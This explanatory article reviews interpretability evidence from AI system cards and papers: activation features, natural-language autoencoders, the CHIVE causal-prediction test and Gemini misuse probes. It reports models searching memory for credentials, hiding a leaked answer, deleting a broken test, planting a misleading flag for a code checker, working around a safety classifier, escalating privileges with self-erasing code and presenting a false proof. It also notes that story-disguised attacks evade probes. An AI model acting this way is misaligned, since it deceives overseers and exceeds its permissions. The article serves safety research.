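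An evaluator can avoid this problem by using prompts that a user might equally well have sent, because the same weights and settings give the same probabilities for the same input, whoever wrote it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses this in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* to argue that evaluation awareness isn't the main reason for that model's better scores, since the model also improved in tests indistinguishable from real use. Williams and colleagues applied the same idea on a large scale by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. Realistic tests are much harder to build for an agent with access to a company's email, files and tools, because the evaluator has to invent the company.

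## Internal evidence in assessments of released models

Developers now examine the activations of their own commercial models before release and publish some of the results in system cards. Unlike a model organism, a commercial model has no planted behaviour against which researchers can check a reading of its activations. They have to judge how far to trust the reading from other evidence, such as what the model wrote, what its training data contained and what happened when they changed its activations.

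Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains some of the most detailed examples. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoder features, persona vectors and emotion vectors. They extracted the emotion vectors by contrasting activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions. They also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe a single activation in words. The cases below come from training or from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version takes overly aggressive actions much less often.

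### A search for credentials

In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the files for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected running processes, and grew stronger as it scanned memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying raw memory. The verbaliser's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but that neither the features nor the verbaliser gives clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. The evidence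 for the first conclusion is also limited, because copying another program's memory is a security matter, and a security feature might be active simply because the command is in the text.

The researchers then steered the model with the unsafe-code feature. When they subtracted it, the model no longer considered searching memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a lot of it, the model also searched memory less often, because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common and stronger steering made it less common.

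This experiment shows that the feature affects the behaviour, but that its activity isn't a simple gauge of risk, since more activity can lead to either the bad action or a refusal. Features for persisting after failure were also active, and Anthropic speculates from this that the model went ahead because its drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. The steering experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it changed only the unsafe-code feature.

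### Conclusions without an intervention

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a query that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval, writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

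No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active when the model chose the interval. Anthropic does not report intervening on any of these features.

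The model's written reasoning already shows that it chose the interval to look plausible, so the features add little to the case for concealment. They matter more for the claim that the query was an accident, but the only evidence they provide for it is that certain features were inactive. Such evidence can be weak. In another episode in the same system card, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of the tokens, yet the researchers found no active sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suggests that the autoencoder may be too small to have learned such a feature. The autoencoder could also have missed an intention to look up the answer.

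Sometimes the verbaliser supplies most of the evidence. In one case, the model was asked to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and, at the top of its script, set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True. Its text never mentioned a grader, but one of the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic states that it didn't test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote. A reader of the script might have become suspicious without the verbaliser, because an unused variable with a false label is hard to explain except as a message to whoever checks the work.

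The two tools can also suggest different conclusions. When a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model agreed that the block was right but then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, without showing that the model considered it wrong.

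The summary at the front of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* makes a stronger claim than the detailed analysis supports. It concludes from the features that earlier versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive", and the episodes it lists appear to include this one.

### Emotion vectors and situations

Anthropic has better causal evidence about destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Its researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action, then steered the model as it continued them. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless turns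 in similar transcripts, which is consistent with the steering results.

The system card also reports that a "desperate" vector became more active when the model kept failing at a task, sometimes before the model gamed the task's scoring. One task was to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The vector rose through the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. Vectors for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

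Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic doesn't report emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features together for the episodes of concealment or repeated failure. The published results therefore fit two explanations. The model may have internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behavior. Or it may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors may capture part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. On the situational view, activation of the "desperate" vector falls when any way forward appears, including a dishonest one.

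Some of the evidence favours the situational view. Perfectionism is a personality trait and paranoia is an emotional state, yet steering towards either makes the model more careful. Peiris also cites earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering towards desperation made the model game the scoring more often without making its text sound desperate. Steering away from calm also increased gaming, but the text was visibly agitated.

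The argument from the incorrect proof is less convincing. Peiris finds it odd, on the emotional view, that positive vectors rose when the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also criticises the emotional view for being hard to falsify. The situational view is hard to falsify too, because once a result is known, it is easy to describe a situation that fits it.

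The critique includes no new experiments, but it proposes a test that Anthropic could run on episodes it has already analysed. In one of them, the model gained privileges it wasn't supposed to have by adding code to a configuration file that was designed to disable itself afterwards. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested excitement while the model worked out the exploit and an effort to avoid detection while it cleaned up. Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors throughout the episode. If they were flat during the clean-up while features for concealment were strongly active, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss this kind of misconduct.

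Peiris also suggests measuring how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. For the unsafe-code feature, Anthropic reports a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the three nearest emotion vectors, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The steering results for destructive actions would still hold whatever the tests found, because they don't depend on what the vectors represent.

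### How a natural-language autoencoder works

The verbaliser in these cases is half of a natural-language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. It scores a description of an activation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, because nobody knows everything the activation encodes and so nobody can mark the description as right or wrong.

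Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z that is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns by supervised training and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

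Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.4, and both errors were typical, the share of variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

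This objective does not require z to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the share of variation in the activations that they explained, which is evidence against a hidden code. But at least a fifth of that variation remains unexplained, and nobody knows whether it contains anything that matters for safety.

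### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

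Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. These examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder, so this case is much stronger than one based on descriptions alone. Retraining the model without them would be an even stronger test.

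In another case, concerning honesty, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the problem. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They checked part of this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly sparse autoencoder features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed before the calculator ran, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from but provide less evidence about whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

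Researchers can also use the reconstructor to steer the model. They edit a description, rebuild activations from both versions, and steer with the difference between them. Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyming couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, the model often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, though steering worked only about half the time.

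The autoencoder also detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoder's descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test. It also counted as aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

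More realistic prompts tended to lower measured awareness, as they should if the method works. Such checks can show whether a measure moves in the right direction, but not whether a rate of 20% means the model recognised a fifth of the tests. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model organism with a known secret. This was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 based on the model organism in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in the software that scores models' answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One bias rewarded recipes that contain chocolate. To succeed, an auditing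 agent had to find that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented faults in the scoring.

Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. They also did better when they could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either setting. When agents could search only the data from the first phase of training, they usually found the invented study almost immediately, and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. It mainly helped agents recognise what the odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number they found.

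Two details make the result harder to interpret. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so it had its own knowledge of the invented study. When it mentioned the study, it might have been using that knowledge instead of the activation it was given. Such a mention would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model was representing at that moment. The researchers also changed an earlier scoring rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have favoured the autoencoder, though they checked the new rule against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

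The choice of layer also mattered. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying idea that the scoring was faulty. An auditor who tried only that layer would have missed this idea.

The best-documented fault of the method is confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about a model's beliefs that way. Rules for judging claims about a text's topic may not work for claims about the model's motives.

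The verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long session to read.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if circumstances changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test three activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They call their method CHIVE.

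In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, which took arguments named max and min. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, usually as 2 to 9. The argument names evidently caused the mistake, since Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses after an AI agent renamed them a and b and left the calculation unchanged.

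CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

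The test set for Gemma had 1,294 claims. Before filtering, half of the claims were true. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also read Gemma's activations by calling one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools helped. Adding a tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different limits on calls and tokens, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, or with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

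Several of the researchers had helped to develop these tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The design might still favour reading the transcript, because the agent that chose the edits worked from text and would miss any cause that nobody could think of from the text. But the predictor had to separate true claims from false ones that had seemed just as promising, and the tools didn't help with that. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded behaviours with vague causes, and when they put those behaviours back, they found no benefit from the tools.

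### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor recognize that the names were misleading. Other outputs left out important information or misled it, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but both were normally already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed to know whether one caused the other. For true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated such a link only 0.6% of the time.

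This also helps explain why such tools can work on model organisms, since narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. Gemma's mistake came from two words in the prompt, so its activations need not have looked unusual. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations at one point may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools may fail to extract it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

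Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the autoencoder contributed to the earlier successes. They took four behaviours from the natural-language autoencoder paper, including the switch to Russian and the misreported calculation, described them to two older Claude models, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the paper's reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, so their wording may have hinted at them. A guess among the first three also still needs testing, whereas in the Russian case the autoencoder's descriptions gave researchers a reason to look in a particular place.

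In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons for not dismissing the tools. Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Deceiving a grader is more elaborate, and a model may represent it more distinctly. Auditors also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average one. Finally, many statements in system cards concern what a model believed, and editing a prompt doesn't measure that directly.

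Statements about what a model believes often imply causal claims. If a model regarded its workaround as legitimate, as Anthropic suggests about the permissions setting, this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have used the workaround without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. Their findings don't cover steering, which they excluded because it comes too close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

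They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Such a comparison would take little work. For the leaked database answer, Anthropic could show a second analyst the session without the features and ask whether the model was hiding something. If the analyst said yes and quoted the model's remark about the interval, the features would only have confirmed what was already visible in the transcript.

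### Probes that check users' requests

Google DeepMind uses internal measurements to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes a prompt and estimate whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. The work informed probes that now run in Gemini products. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same prompt.

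Long prompts caused the most trouble. An ordinary linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a request for an attack contains 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −0.5. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.55, so a probe with a cut-off of zero detects the attack. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is about −0.5, and the probe misses it.

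Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a million harmless tokens offer many chances for one to score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares this probe with other methods. None of the probes in the table were trained on long prompts, and the long test prompts contained up to about a million tokens.

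| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

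The linear probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks but nearly every long one. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its miss rate to 1.34%, but training took 22 times the resources. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting cut-offs.

Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness for the selected probe, which missed more than two in five of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story (last column). When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors overall than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

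These probes are easier to validate than readings of a model's motives because security experts can label a request by reading it, without knowing what Gemini believes. The classifier in the last row has no access to the activations of the model it protects, yet its weighted error was 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. The main advantage of using activations here is therefore lower cost, and the probe's success is not evidence that activations reveal anything a reader of the prompt couldn't see.

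A flag also doesn't predict how Gemini will respond. Two models could both represent a request as an attack, and one might refuse while the other wrote the malware. The probe helps estimate how common such requests are, though the estimate would be too low if many attackers disguised theirs. An evaluator would still have to test the model's responses to learn how often it complies.
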